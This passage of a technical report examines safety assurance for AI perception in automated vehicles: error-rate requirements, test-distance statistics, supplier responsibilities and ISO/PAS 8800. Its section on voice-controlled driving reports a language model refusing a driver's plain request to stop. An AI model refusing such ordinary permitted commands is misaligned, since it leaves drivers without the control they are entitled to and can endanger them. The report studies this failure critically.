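| 34 frames (3.4 seconds) | 1.9% | 0.9 |
| 100 frames (10 seconds) | 3.6% | 1.8 |
| The whole approach, every time | 5% | 2.5 |

The percentage also depends on where the car spends its time. Queuing for thirty seconds in front of a clearly visible sign adds 300 correct frames to the count but makes no difference to safety.

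In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), a simulated car followed another vehicle and sometimes failed to detect it. The number of collisions depended much more on how long these failures lasted than on the overall detection rate. Even with a low detection rate, the car could avoid a collision if the failures were short enough.

A requirement can account for this by referring to sequences of frames. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) gives the example that the system must classify an object correctly in at least 4 out of 5 frames. Applied to every five successive frames, this rules out two misses in a row. Although 4 out of 5 is only 80%, a detector that is right in 95% of frames can fail the requirement badly if its misses occur close together.

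False detections raise the same problem. At 10 frames a second, a 1% rate means one false stop sign every ten seconds on average. If the errors are independent, ignoring any sign that is not detected in three successive frames reduces this to about one every 28 hours. But if the detector mistakes a certain type of advertising board for a stop sign, it will probably do so for as long as the board is in view. A board that is visible for three seconds every five minutes also produces a 1% rate, but its false detections would pass the three-frame rule 12 times an hour. Requiring more frames would help a little, but it would delay the detection of real signs. Hawkins mentions another remedy, comparing detections with the car's GPS position.

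### Linking crashes to frames

Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, noticed this kind of gap in an earlier published template for a safety argument. The template included a claim that the vehicle would have at most 89 crashes per million miles and a claim that an object detector identified traffic lights correctly in 87% of images. It did not show how the detector's performance affected the crash rate.

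Their own method starts with a limit on crashes caused by perception errors and divides it among "hazardous misperception patterns". Each pattern combines a driving scenario with the sequences of errors that would cause a crash in it. For example, a car is waiting to turn left, and its detector misses an oncoming car for long enough that the turn appears safe. The team uses analysis and experiments to identify these sequences. It then estimates how often the scenario arises and how often the detector would produce such a sequence, with separate estimates for the different conditions that affect perception. The last step is to set limits for errors in single frames, such as missing a vehicle within 20 metres, though a miss much further away may not count at all.

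The method takes a lot of work, and its result depends on whether the team has found all the dangerous sequences. It also assumes that the rest of the car works as designed. But it produces a number that relates to the safety of the whole vehicle, and a supplier can test a detector against that number.

### Data requirements and component tests

Hawkins replaces the three safety requirements with one quality metric, a mean average precision (mAP) of at least 0.90. Average precision combines how many of the real signs a detector finds with how many of its detections are correct, across all settings of its confidence threshold. A detection counts as correct if its box in the image overlaps the true box sufficiently. The mAP is the mean of the average precision over all object classes.

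A detector that finds 90% of stop signs, never finds the rest and makes no false detections has an average precision of 0.90. It meets the 0.90 threshold but misses twice as many frames as the 95% requirement allows. Hawkins says the team has to justify the threshold by showing that it satisfies the three safety requirements, but a threshold of 0.90 alone can't do this for missed signs.

Position is also a problem because the metric compares boxes in an image, while the requirement is in metres. For example, a sign 75 centimetres wide and 80 metres away is only about 9 pixels wide in a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels. If the detector draws the box one pixel too wide and too high, the overlap is still 82%, which many benchmarks would accept. But software that estimates distance from the size of the box would place the sign almost 8 metres too close, although the limit is 1.2 metres.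 The safety argument needs the team to show that any position that breaks the distance limit also fails the metric, but Hawkins asks them to show the converse, that an overlap too poor for the metric also breaks the distance limit.

A further requirement is that the detector reach 0.90 across a range of rain, fog, glare, light, obscured signs and damaged signs. From these, Hawkins derives five data requirements:

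| Data requirement | What the team did |
|---|---|
| Images represent those from the car's own camera | Used another camera with comparable performance and the same resolution |
| All signs are ones found on UK roads | Collected images in Germany and removed signs that do not apply |
| Each box contains the entire sign, even if something partly hides it | Trained the labellers and checked random samples |
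| Every type of sign has the same number of samples | Merged rare wildlife warnings into one class and used fewer speed limit signs |
| The data cover every viable combination of conditions | Added synthetic images, because there were too few with heavy rain |

The last requirement is demanding because the listed conditions have 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. The dataset has about 52,000 images in 43 classes, or roughly 1,200 per class if the classes are equal in size. Even after impossible combinations are excluded, there may be less than one real image of a stop sign per combination on average. Synthetic images can fill the gaps, but the team then has to show that synthetic rain affects the detector in the same way as real rain.

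The team trained many candidate models and picked one with a good balance between missed signs and false detections. People who had not worked on the model then created a separate set of images for verification, in line with the rule against reusing test data. They included extreme conditions and difficult combinations, such as fog with a partly hidden sign in low light. The chosen model kept its mAP of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5 on an artificial scale. If that is not enough, the carmaker may have to restrict the function to lighter fog.

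Hawkins also wants the detector to spot stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver. The haze test can't show this without a comparison with human drivers. The tests also score individual images, so they do not measure how long the detector keeps missing a sign, which determines whether the car stops.

### Two incompatible limits for hands-off driving

In their hands-off example, Abbaspour and colleagues derive numerical requirements for the module that checks whether the car is on a suitable motorway. The module must classify the road correctly at least 99% of the time, with no more than one false classification in ten hours of continuous operation. It must also produce a confidence score at least five times a second.

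If the module also classifies the road five times a second, it produces 10 × 3,600 × 5 = 180,000 outputs in ten hours. An accuracy of 99% allows 1,800 of them to be wrong, but the other half of the same requirement allows only one, which would be an accuracy of about 99.9994%. A supplier who tests only for 99% accuracy could deliver a module that passes the test but makes 1,800 times as many errors as the carmaker can accept.

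"One false classification" could also mean one continuous episode, however many outputs it includes. The two limits are then compatible, but only because they allow the module to be wrong for 1% of ten hours, or six minutes, without interruption. At 100 km/h, that is long enough to drive 10 kilometres with hands off the wheel on the wrong road, so the requirement would also need a maximum duration for each episode. Abbaspour and colleagues require the car to alert the driver and slow down if the confidence score falls below 0.80, but this helps only if the score is that low when the module is wrong.

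Accuracy also counts a refusal to offer the feature on a motorway, which is merely annoying, the same as an offer on the wrong road. It depends on the test route as well. If the test cars spend 99% of their time on motorways, a module that always outputs "motorway" scores 99% even if it ignores its input.

Quality metrics such as accuracy and mean average precision (mAP) are useful for comparing two versions of a model, and improving them usually makes the car safer. A safety requirement, however, has to limit how often a particular dangerous error occurs, per hour, per kilometre or per encounter, and keep it from lasting longer than the car can tolerate.

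The limit of one false classification in ten hours also has to be consistent with the target for the whole vehicle. Abbaspour and colleagues give the example of one undesired event per million kilometres. At an average of 100 km/h, one false classification in ten hours is one per 1,000 kilometres, so no more than one in 1,000 false classifications may lead to an undesired event. The carmaker needs evidence that the other safeguards and the driver catch the other 999. If they catch only 99%, the limit for the module has to be tightened to one false classification in 100 hours.

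### How far the test cars have to drive

A team can try to demonstrate the vehicle-level target directly on the road. Suppose a system is just unacceptable, with a true rate λ of one event per million kilometres. If events are independent and occur at a constant average rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of seeing none in a distance *d* is e<sup>−λd</sup>. The team wants such a system to pass no more than 5% of the time:

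e<sup>−λd</sup> = 0.05

d = −ln(0.05) / λ ≈ 3.0 million kilometres

For 95% confidence, the test cars have to drive about three million kilometres without an event. At 800 kilometres a day each, 20 cars would need a little over six months. The 95% means that a system that does not meet the requirement would pass the test at most about 5% of the time. Betschinske and colleagues warn against the common mistake of reading it as a 95% probability that a system that has passed meets the requirement.

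The calculation assumes that the test routes represent the roads, weather and traffic that customers will meet, that the software does not change during the test and that someone notices every event. It also assumes that events are independent, which is false if one stretch of road always confuses the camera, because each car that passes it adds another event.

The team can allow for some events if it decides on the number beforehand. The distances, in millions of kilometres, are then:

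| Confidence | No events | Up to one event | Up to two events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | 1.1 | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| 95% | 3.0 | 4.7 | 6.3 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 6.6 | 8.4 |

ISO 21448 uses 67% in its example but does not prescribe a confidence level. Going from 67% to 99% multiplies the distance by about 4.2. (Betschinske and colleagues give a factor of 4.6, which would be correct for a starting point of 63%.)

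If an event happens in a test that allows none, the system has failed, and the team may not simply keep driving. If the team extended the test to 4.7 million kilometres and accepted the system as long as no second event occurred, a system that is only just unacceptable would have two chances to pass, and its probability of passing would rise from 5% to 7.6%. Depending on how serious the event was, the team has to change the system and restart the test from zero.

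A system that meets the target can also fail the test. With an event rate half the permissible one, it has only a 22% chance of driving three million kilometres without an event, and even at a tenth of the permissible rate it fails about a quarter of the time. A company that wants to pass on the first attempt therefore has to build a system far safer than the target requires, or plan a longer test that allows a few events.

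#### Ways to shorten the test

Betschinske and colleagues assessed ten ways to reduce the distance that must be driven in testing. All had gaps or other substantial shortcomings, and none could fully replace driving on real roads.

The formula from ISO 21448 is one of the better options. In the lane example, directly testing the limit of one injury per 100 million kilometres would take 300 million kilometres, whereas testing for lane departures takes three million. This reduction is only as reliable as the three probabilities in the formula.

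A team can also count a more frequent event, such as an emergency braking system wrongly predicting a collision without going on to brake, which may happen often. These false predictions take less driving to measure, but the team also needs to know how often one leads to braking. Recordings from older cars could help with this if the team can show that the new system makes similar false predictions on them. Betschinske and colleagues know of no established way to correct the figures if the predictions differ.

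Other methods change the statistics. In a Bayesian analysis, the team starts with an assumption about the likely event rate, called a prior, and updates it with the test results. With a prior that treats all rates as equally likely, the required distance is again 3.0 million kilometres. Jeffreys' prior, which is also widely accepted, reduces it to 1.9 million without any change to the cars or roads. Betschinske and colleagues conclude that Bayesian statistics alone do not justify a shorter test, and recommend the first prior until there is an agreed way to include earlier knowledge.

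Sequential testing lets a team check the results continuously and stop once they are clear. If an event occurs, the team does not have to start again. But sequential testing hardly shortens a test without events. At 99% confidence, it would need less driving than the fixed test only if the team accepted a risk of more than about 92% that a good system would fail the test.

### The objection from Level 3 driving

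*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* describes how BMW and its partners assured the company's first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks away. The paper argues that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes someone has already used ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to break the vehicle-level criterion down into error rates for the AI component, but that this has not happened for Level 3 systems. ISO 21448 suggests such a breakdown but gives only vague guidance on how to do it.

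Numerical safety requirements are manageable up to Level 2 because a driver is watching. A simple limit on steering force prevents movements that no driver could correct, and the driver corrects the rest. For lane keeping, the analysis might then permit one failure in 1,000 hours, which a team can demonstrate with about 3,000 hours of failure-free driving. At Level 3, nobody is ready to correct the steering immediately, so the permissible failure rate is too low to demonstrate practically by road testing alone. Betschinske and colleagues quote a draft of ISO/TS 5083 under which the appropriate amount of test driving for Level 3 is similar to that for current Level 2 systems. That amount may be realistic, but it can't by itself show that the system meets a much stricter target.

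ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI components and leaves the vehicle analysis to other standards. That is a fair limit on its scope, but it doesn't help a team that finds no method in those standards. The stop-sign use case is meant to show how to apply ISO/PAS 8800 to an automated vehicle, yet it also omits the step from misses per 1,000 miles to 95% of frames.

#### Dividing up the risk

The framework fills the gap with statistics, starting from the injury rates of human drivers. In its example, which uses simplified numbers, manual driving in comparable traffic leads to 150 severe or fatal injuries per billion hours, or 1.5 × 10<sup>−7</sup> per hour. The automated system must have a lower rate, and the framework assigns each hazardous scenario a share of the total.

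In one scenario, the vehicle ahead steers around a car that has stopped partly in the lane. Fleet data show that this happens once in 50 hours. Without a reaction, the automated car always hits the obstacle, and 10% of the crashes are fatal. The team allows one death in a billion hours from this scenario:

permissible failure probability = 10<sup>−9</sup> / (0.02 × 1 × 0.1) = 5 × 10<sup>−7</sup>

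The car may therefore fail to react in one in two million encounters. To estimate so low a probability directly, the team would need about two million successful trials, or about six million for 95% confidence, which is more than anyone can stage on a test track.

The solution is to use a camera, a radar and a lidar (a laser scanner), and to brake if at least two of them detect the obstacle. Each sensor can then be much less reliable than the combined system. In a test with 1,000 encounters, the three sensors miss the obstacle 0, 1 and 2 times. The framework estimates each failure probability as (misses + 1) / (trials + 2), so that a sensor with no misses does not count as perfect. This gives about 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.3%. (In a later example, the paper gives these values ten times too low.) If the sensors fail independently, the chance that at least two miss the same obstacle is about 1.1 ×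 10<sup>−5</sup>. Testing the combined system directly would take about 100 times as many trials to reach the same estimate.

That is still 22 times the permissible probability. But if all three sensors completed about 2,450 encounters without a miss, the same formula would give an estimate at the limit, and that number of trials is realistic.

#### What the calculation depends on

The reduction in testing comes almost entirely from assuming that the sensors fail independently. Suppose that one obstacle in 10,000 is of a kind that both the radar and the lidar miss. The system then fails at least once in 10,000 encounters, 200 times the permissible rate, however good the sensors are otherwise. The 1,000 trials would probably not reveal this. Even if no two sensors missed the same obstacle in any trial, the results would only establish with 95% confidence that joint failures are rarer than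 about 0.3%.

According to the framework, radar and lidar can both have difficulty separating stationary objects from the background, and the obstacle in this scenario is stationary. The framework recommends training the sensors' networks on separate datasets and modelling shared causes. Rain, for example, shortens the distance at which sensors detect an obstacle and lengthens the braking distance, so treating the two distances as unrelated would understate the risk.

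To find such influences, the team varies several conditions at once. In a demonstration with simulated data, 100 trials that changed one condition at a time did not show that the angle of the stopped car affected detection. A set of 96 trials covering all combinations showed the effect, because the angle mattered mainly at higher speeds.

The team then puts the influences into a computer model and simulates the scenario many times. In the example, 100,000 simulated encounters gave a rate of 1.1 × 10<sup>−6</sup> severe or fatal injuries per hour, about seven times the human rate for all scenarios combined. The main reason was the car's speed. The engineers brought the risk within the budget by limiting how much faster the car may drive than the traffic in the next lane, a solution they would not have found from an accuracy score for the camera.

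The framework covers only the scenarios that the team has identified, and no known method can guarantee that the list is complete. It leaves programming errors to the measures in ISO 26262 because there is no accepted way to estimate how likely such errors are. The simulation also depends on simplified models of braking and injuries. BMW used the framework for a system with a narrow operational design domain. A motorway pilot at 130 km/h would have more scenarios and less time to react. According to the paper, the BMW cars are performing within expectations, but it gives no figures.

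The method also needs data that few companies have. The rate of one blocked lane in 50 hours comes from a large fleet of customers' cars, and the voting calculation requires test results from all three sensors in the same encounters. A supplier that makes only the camera has neither, so it can't work out for itself how reliable its model has to be.

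## Dividing responsibility between carmaker, supplier and model provider

The camera supplier depends on the carmaker for its safety requirements. The carmaker relies on the supplier to know what the training images contain, and the supplier may rely on another company for the labels. The car industry has established ways of dividing assurance work among companies, but most were designed for conventional parts and software.

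### The development interface agreement

Clause 5 of ISO 26262 Part 8 applies when several companies share the safety work on a product. The customer and supplier must draw up a development interface agreement (DIA), in which they name a safety manager on each side, assign the safety activities and list the documents they will exchange.

Suppose a carmaker orders the lane camera with an ASIL B requirement for the lane position. The supplier has to show that it met the requirement and hand over the agreed test reports and safety analyses. The carmaker still has to justify choosing ASIL B and show that the whole car is safe. Even if the supplier does the hazard analysis, the carmaker has to verify it.

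A DIA written for conventional software will probably list requirements, designs and tests but no datasets. ISO's published contents list for ISO/PAS 8800 includes dataset requirements, dataset safety analysis and dataset maintenance, which could be added to the DIA. If they are left out, a supplier can fulfil the agreement without telling the carmaker anything about the images in the datasets.

### Components built for an unknown vehicle

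Suppliers often develop a component before they have a customer for it. ISO 26262 allows them to treat it as a "safety element out of context", which means they assume the safety requirements it will have to meet in a future vehicle. The supplier documents the assumed requirements and shows that the component meets them. The carmaker then has to check the assumptions against the real vehicle. If one is wrong, someone has to change the component or the vehicle, or show that the difference does no harm.

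For example, the supplier may assume that the lane camera sits 1.3 metres above the road, and the carmaker may install it in a van at 2.1 metres. On a flat road, software that calculates distances from the assumed height would place everything at 62% of its true distance. A marking 1.8 metres to the side would seem to be 1.1 metres away, so the van might steer away from it unnecessarily. Anyone can find this mistake by measuring the camera's height, provided that the supplier recorded the height it assumed.

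A trained model also depends on unwritten assumptions in its training data. If nearly all the images come from cameras 1.3 metres above the road, the model may detect markings less reliably from a van, even when the correct height is entered. The supplier should therefore also describe the training data, including the number of images for each country, mounting height and type of weather. The carmaker can compare these figures with its operational design domain, but the comparison will miss any property that was not counted.

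### Supplier monitoring and bought-in products

Assessors use Automotive SPICE's supplier monitoring process, ACQ.4, to rate the buyer. In the camera supplier's project, they check how well that company monitors its own suppliers, such as the firm that labels its images. According to the March 2026 edition of VDA's rating guidelines, the agreement between the two companies has to cover the scope of the work, the relevant standards, the information they exchange, joint reviews, responsibilities and a way to escalate problems. The buyer then has to review the supplier's work and progress, and act if something goes wrong.

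The guidelines also require the buyer of a product developed outside the assessed project to have its own pass and fail criteria and evidence that the product met them. If more than two development partners are involved, they have to document and sign their commitments. If a carmaker delivers software to the supplier and breaks the agreed rules for it, the assessor records this in the report without lowering the supplier's rating.

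These rules only partly fit a trained model. VDA's table of the processes to evaluate for each kind of external product includes neither the machine learning processes nor data management. An assessor who follows the table would examine a bought-in lane model as software and might never ask about its training images.

ACQ.4 also excludes products that come without support, such as open-source software. A team that builds its lane model on a free pre-trained network has no supplier to monitor, so it must rely on its own acceptance tests. The guidelines are inconsistent about models bought off the shelf. The chapter on ACQ.4 says that monitoring may include the seller, but the table reserves ACQ.4 for contracted development suppliers. A carmaker that wants its camera supplier to monitor the seller should require this in the contract.

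### A perception model from three companies

Suppose a supplier sells a lane model to a carmaker, and a separate firm labels the supplier's images. The carmaker sets the operational design domain and integrates the model into the car. A sensible division of the work might look like this, though the contracts can change it:

| Subject | Who holds the information | Who carries the duty | Do they differ? |
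|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Carmaker, which knows the hazards and what the steering can tolerate | Carmaker for the safety requirements, supplier for deriving model and data requirements | Partly |
| Data coverage | Carmaker knows where the car will drive, supplier knows what the images show | Supplier | Partly |
| Label quality | Labelling firm | Supplier | Yes |
| Model testing | Supplier | Supplier | No |
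| Integration | Carmaker knows the vehicle, supplier knows the model's limits | Carmaker | Partly |
| Field monitoring | Carmaker, through its customers' cars | Carmaker for finding problems, supplier for correcting the model | Partly |

Assurance is most likely to fail where the responsible company lacks some or all of the information it needs. Two interview studies describe how this happens. *Automotive Perception Software Development* (Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues, 2023) is based on interviews with 19 people from three carmakers, a supplier and a labelling company in the Swedish car industry. *RE for AI in Practice* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025) is based on interviews with 20 people from six companies and four research organisations in Europe.

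#### Requirements and data coverage

One interviewee told Heyn and colleagues that customers' requirements were usually very abstract, for example that the system should never miss a pedestrian. No model can achieve this, so the interviewee broke such requests down into something feasible. A supplier in this position effectively decides how many missed pedestrians are acceptable without knowing how the car will react to a miss.

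The operational design domain also changes during a project. A system safety engineer described how the team repeatedly finds conditions the function cannot handle and restricts the function until the remaining conditions are acceptable. The supplier may therefore be collecting images for a domain the carmaker has already changed. The DIA should state how quickly the carmaker must tell the supplier about such changes and who pays for new images.

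Interviewees also had no agreed way to measure whether data are varied enough. One asked how to tell whether a dataset covered a wide enough variety of children, rather than just enough children. A contract that calls for "representative" data is therefore hard to enforce. The carmaker can at least specify a minimum number of images for conditions it knows to be dangerous, such as tar strips on a wet road in low sun.

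#### Label quality

People at one company told Heyn and colleagues that inconsistent labels were a bigger problem than imprecise outlines. Labels become inconsistent when hundreds of labellers interpret the same instructions differently. In a later workshop, consistency received five of the 31 votes on labelling problems, more than any other problem, and pixel precision received none. The vote was small, but the studies agree on this point. Saeeda and colleagues give the example of labellers who do not know whether a construction worker counts as a pedestrian.

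One interviewee, a quality expert at a labelling company, described cutting manual checks from 10% to 5% of the labels under time pressure. In the lane example, the supplier is responsible for label quality but would learn of such a cut only if the contract required the labelling firm to report it. Another interviewee could not trace which version of the labels had caused which problem. The contract should therefore also require the firm to record which version of the instructions it used for each batch and how often its labellers disagreed.

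The carmaker is even further from the labels. Suppliers normally show development details only in on-site reviews because they regard them as intellectual property. But an interviewee pointed out to Heyn and colleagues that a carmaker cannot simply take the supplier's word that the model works. One solution is for the carmaker to collect test images with its own cars, have a different firm label them, and withhold the images from the supplier. This test could reveal that the model follows tar strips even if all the supplier's labels contain the same mistake. It would not reveal the cause, and the carmaker would pay for labelling twice.

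Several interviewees preferred a partnership to a purchase based on a fixed specification. In a partnership, the carmaker and supplier adjust the goals as they learn more, which suits machine learning, but each may assume that the other is doing a shared task. A partnership therefore needs a DIA at least as much as a purchase does, and the companies have to keep it up to date.

#### Integration and field monitoring

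The carmaker can invalidate the supplier's test results without changing the model. Suppose the supplier tests the lane model with a confidence threshold of 0.5, so the camera reports every marking the model scores above that value. The carmaker then raises the threshold to 0.7 because the camera reports too many false markings. The camera will now also miss more worn markings, and the supplier's test report no longer describes how it performs in the car.

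VDA calls such settings application parameters. Under its rules, the assessor lowers the rating of a project management practice if another party can alter these parameters and the responsibilities are unclear. VDA suggests assigning responsibility for each parameter in an addendum to the interface agreement. For the threshold, the addendum could allow the carmaker to choose any value within a range that the supplier has tested.

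Once the car is on sale, the carmaker has the recordings that show where the model fails, and the supplier has the training data needed to correct it. VDA advises projects to clarify which data they must keep after production starts so that they can retrain efficiently. If the supplier deletes that data or goes out of business, the carmaker may find a problem that nobody can fix without collecting the data again.

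### Language models from outside the car industry

A carmaker can negotiate with the supplier of a lane model, but it has much less influence over a large language model that an AI company trained for general use. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, 2026), from the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover, examines proposals to let such models turn a driver's spoken commands into driving actions.

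Assurance can be divided into two parts. Upstream assurance concerns the model's general behaviour, which depends on data and training decisions that only the provider controls. Downstream assurance concerns what the model does in a particular car, and is the responsibility of the company that integrates it. The integrator has to show that the car is safe, but cannot trace the model's behaviour back to its training data. It could demand that traceability from a supplier that built a model for the car.

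#### Delays of several seconds

Feakins and colleagues tested this with Talk2Drive, an open-source system that transcribes the driver's speech and passes it to a language model, which chooses a script that controls the vehicle. They spoke the same 30 commands to the system with each of four models and measured the time until it had an answer:

| Model | Mean delay | Longest delay | Distance at 100 km/h during the mean delay |
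|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8 s | 4.6 s | 51 m |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.1 s | 4.5 s | 86 m |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.7 s | 5.2 s | 101 m |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 17.5 s (language model alone) | 105.1 s | 486 m |

Feakins and colleagues conclude that models that reason step by step before answering are entirely unsuitable for cars. This goes beyond their evidence, which comes from one such model in one configuration and an abandoned attempt to test another. All four models have also been superseded. But a faster model alone would not remove the delay, because transcribing the speech took 1.2 to 1.6 seconds on average. The delay depends on the whole chain, so the integrator has to set a limit for the total and test the slowest responses as well as the average.

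#### A refused command to stop

ISO/PAS 8800 defines value alignment as behaviour "aligned with human values and with the expected human intent of the system". In one test, the driver said "Stop here please", and GPT-3.5 Turbo replied that it could not assist. AI companies train models to refuse harmful requests, which makes sense in a chat, but in a car a refusal may be dangerous.

In another test, the driver asked the car to slow down and move to the right lane. The transcription was empty, and the system using Claude Opus 4.5 chose to move to the left lane. The integration failed as much as the model did, since ordinary software could have blocked any action when there was no text to interpret. A simple rule would also have helped with the refused stop. Feakins and colleagues compared the models with a keyword-matching program, which chose the correct action for that command.

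The models agreed with the keyword program on 57% to 70% of the commands, but these figures do not measure accuracy because the program itself made mistakes, such as answering "Please speed up" with a change to the left lane. With only 30 commands, the experiment shows that dangerous failures can happen but not how common they are, and Feakins and colleagues present it that way.

#### Why the safety argument stays incomplete

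Feakins and colleagues map five methods that ISO/PAS 8800 suggests for value alignment to language models:

- Adversarial testing can look for harmful capabilities in general or for failures in the particular car.
- An ethical framework can structure the case that the system is ethically acceptable.
- Value specification means telling the model in plain text how to behave. AI companies do this routinely, but it is unproven in safety-critical uses.
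- Reward modelling changes the model through further training on human or AI feedback. It takes a lot of resources and is generally up to the provider.
- Robustness testing checks the model on a well-defined task.

They then try to build a safety argument against delayed steering, with one branch for value misalignment and one for latency. Neither branch is complete, because they could not say how a monitor would recognize a misaligned command and most of the models were too slow. They also criticize ISO/PAS 8800 for covering value alignment in only a few short sections, although AI researchers consider it a central safety problem.

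The criticism of the standard is fair, but adding text on alignment would not give the carmaker access to the model's training. The design of the system matters more. If the language model may only propose manoeuvres, and conventional software checks that each one is safe before the car carries it out, much of the assurance moves to software that the carmaker controls. The check could not establish whether the driver had asked for the manoeuvre, but an unwanted lane change into a free lane is far less dangerous than one into another car.

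### AI outside the vehicle

ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI within the vehicle and its interactions with AI elsewhere, but not the development of AI elements outside the vehicle. A model such as GPT-5.2 runs on its provider's servers, so its development is out of scope. Developers of AI outside the vehicle can follow safety guidance from their own field or, where none exists, use ISO/PAS 8800 as a reference.

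For example, a map company might use AI to find lanes in aerial images for a cloud map, which a carmaker then uses to decide where drivers may take their hands off the wheel. If the map is divided into 100-metre sections and one in 1,000 is wrong, a car will encounter an error every 100 kilometres on average. ISO/PAS 8800 covers what the car does with an incorrect section but not how the map company trained its model.

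Under this division, the carmaker is responsible for the car's safety even when the map is wrong, out of date or unavailable. For example, it can have the car compare the map with the camera image and withdraw the hands-off feature when the two disagree. The map company is responsible to the carmaker for meeting the terms of their contract, such as a maximum error rate and a deadline for reporting known errors. Legal liability is a separate question. If the carmaker stores the map in the car at the factory, one could argue that the AI was only a software tool, for which ISO/PAS 8800 has no specific guidelines either.

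Remote monitoring affects safety less directly. A server might use AI to search recordings from customers' cars for unusual scenes and send them to engineers. If it overlooks the tar strips, the engineers don't find out that cars are already steering wrongly, though the server doesn't cause the error. The carmaker should be responsible for this failure too, because it relies on the monitoring to claim that the cars remain safe. It can test the server by adding 100 known cases of tar strips to the recordings and counting how many the server finds. If the supplier runs the server, the DIA should include this test and a deadline for reporting what the server finds.

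### Tools that use AI

ISO (2024) also states that ISO/PAS 8800 has no specific guidelines for software tools that use AI, although Clause 15 covers confidence in the tools that developers use to build AI models. An automatic image labeller is both kinds of tool. The team can use Clause 15 to assess whether the labeller's errors could reach the lane model, but has to work out its own way to check a tool that is also a trained model.

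VDA leaves this duty with the company that uses the tool, so the company cannot rely only on the vendor's promise of accuracy. It needs clear criteria for handling the risks, and assessors may also look for version control of the tool and its settings, because the tool's behaviour can change over time.

For their master's thesis, *Safe AI Compliance in CI/CD for Software-Defined Vehicles*, Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld (2026) asked six practitioners where AI tools could help with ISO/PAS 8800. The resulting scheme rates data work as highly suitable for automation, and the practitioners insisted that humans remain accountable. But accountability alone does not ensure good labels. A reviewer who sees a lane wrongly drawn along a tar strip may be more likely to accept it than someone starting with an unmarked image would be to draw it. The team should therefore have people label some images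 from scratch and compare their labels with the tool's.

### Who owns the training data inside a company

In twelve earlier interviews, Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld found that some practitioners knew ISO/PAS 8800 but that companies had no formal way of applying it. The quality, functional safety and SOTIF departments can therefore all claim responsibility for the training data, or all leave it to someone else. The findings of the interview studies support an argument for each department, but do not settle which should be responsible.

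The quality department can argue that most data problems are ordinary quality problems. For example, labellers disagree, instructions change and nobody knows which version a batch followed. Quality staff already handle such problems with suppliers of other products. A central data collection may also serve many projects, including some with only QM ratings, which may have no safety team. But an average error rate can look good even when all the errors affect one dangerous situation.

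Functional safety staff can argue that training data determine how a safety-related component behaves and so need the same discipline as its software. If a batch of wrong labels can make the car leave its lane, someone with the authority to stop a release should control the data. One researcher interviewed by Saeeda and colleagues recommended starting with the data problems that could pose an unacceptable safety risk. However, functional safety teams look mainly for faults, so they may overlook missing conditions, such as wet roads, in a dataset that contains no errors.

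The SOTIF team's best argument for maintaining the image collection is that it knows which conditions trigger dangerous errors, so it can best judge which images are missing. In 16 of the 19 interviews by Saeeda and colleagues, interviewees mentioned gaps in the coverage of rare or ambiguous cases. But the SOTIF team usually works on one function, and may have little interest in maintaining a collection that other projects use, or little experience managing labellers.

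The dispute becomes serious when money is short. Suppose the lane project can afford either 10,000 new images of wet roads or a second, independent set of labels for 10,000 existing ones. The SOTIF team will probably want the new images, and the quality department will probably want the second set of labels. The people Heyn and colleagues interviewed agreed that labelling costs rise linearly with the number of images but exponentially with label quality, so the company cannot maximize both.

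Saeeda and colleagues recommend teams that combine several kinds of expertise. This helps with writing good instructions, but a team without a leader may not be able to decide whether images or labels take priority. The quality department could reasonably manage the data collection, while the SOTIF team specifies its coverage and functional safety staff decide which labelling errors need independent checks. If they cannot agree on the budget, whoever has to sign the safety argument for the lane function should decide, since that person will have to defend any gaps in the data.

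## Assessing the evidence, releasing the vehicle and retraining the model

Whoever signs the safety argument for the lane function can usually draw on three judgements by other people. Assessors have rated the supplier's processes under Automotive SPICE, a functional safety assessor has examined the work under ISO 26262, and someone has evaluated the assurance argument for the AI component under ISO/PAS 8800. They may all have read the same model test report for different purposes.

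### Three judgements before release

| | Automotive SPICE process assessment | ISO 26262 functional safety assessment | ISO/PAS 8800 evaluation of the assurance argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | How one project carries out selected processes | Whether a vehicle function, or a part of it, has achieved functional safety | Whether the evidence supports the claim that the AI component is safe enough |
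| Assessor | At least two certified assessors | A person with the necessary skills and authority, often with a team | A person the project should name in its safety plan |
| Independence | No conflicts of interest | Stricter as the ASIL rises | Best modelled on the ISO 26262 rules |
| Result | A capability level for each process | A recommendation to accept, accept with conditions or reject | A valid argument, or a list of what is missing |

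VDA expects the process assessment team to include someone who knows machine learning if the machine learning processes are in scope. The results allow reliable conclusions about the project for about 12 months and do not normally transfer to another development site. The sponsor, who commissions and pays for the assessment, owns the results by default and can approve removing processes during the assessment. In one of VDA's examples, the scope starts with ten processes, but supplier monitoring and system verification are later removed. The report lists the other eight, all at level 1. A carmaker that looks only at the ratings would see nothing wrong, so it should also ask for the original scope.

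Part 2 of ISO 26262 sets the rules for the functional safety assessment. For ASIL D, the assessor must be independent of the department responsible for the work, including its management, resources and authority to release the product. For ASIL C, the assessor only has to come from another team. ISO 26262 only recommends an assessment for ASIL B, and neither requires nor recommends one for ASIL A. A lane camera developed to ASIL B may therefore reach the carmaker without an assessment, unless the contract requires one.

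In the ISO/PAS 8800 life cycle, as Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld describe it, engineers first evaluate the argument after the AI component has been designed and tested. If the argument fails, the team may have to revise the requirements or add safety measures elsewhere in the vehicle. Engineers evaluate the argument again once the component is part of the vehicle, because a camera that was acceptable on its own may not be acceptable with a particular steering function. The contents list of ISO/PAS 8800 has a heading for the evaluation but none for the evaluator's independence. The safety plan should at least bar the people who trained the model from evaluating the argument.

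### What the capability levels mean

At *level 1*, a process achieves its purpose. For model testing, this means the team has tested the model against its requirements, though it may have done so in a rush and with a plan that one engineer had mostly not written down.

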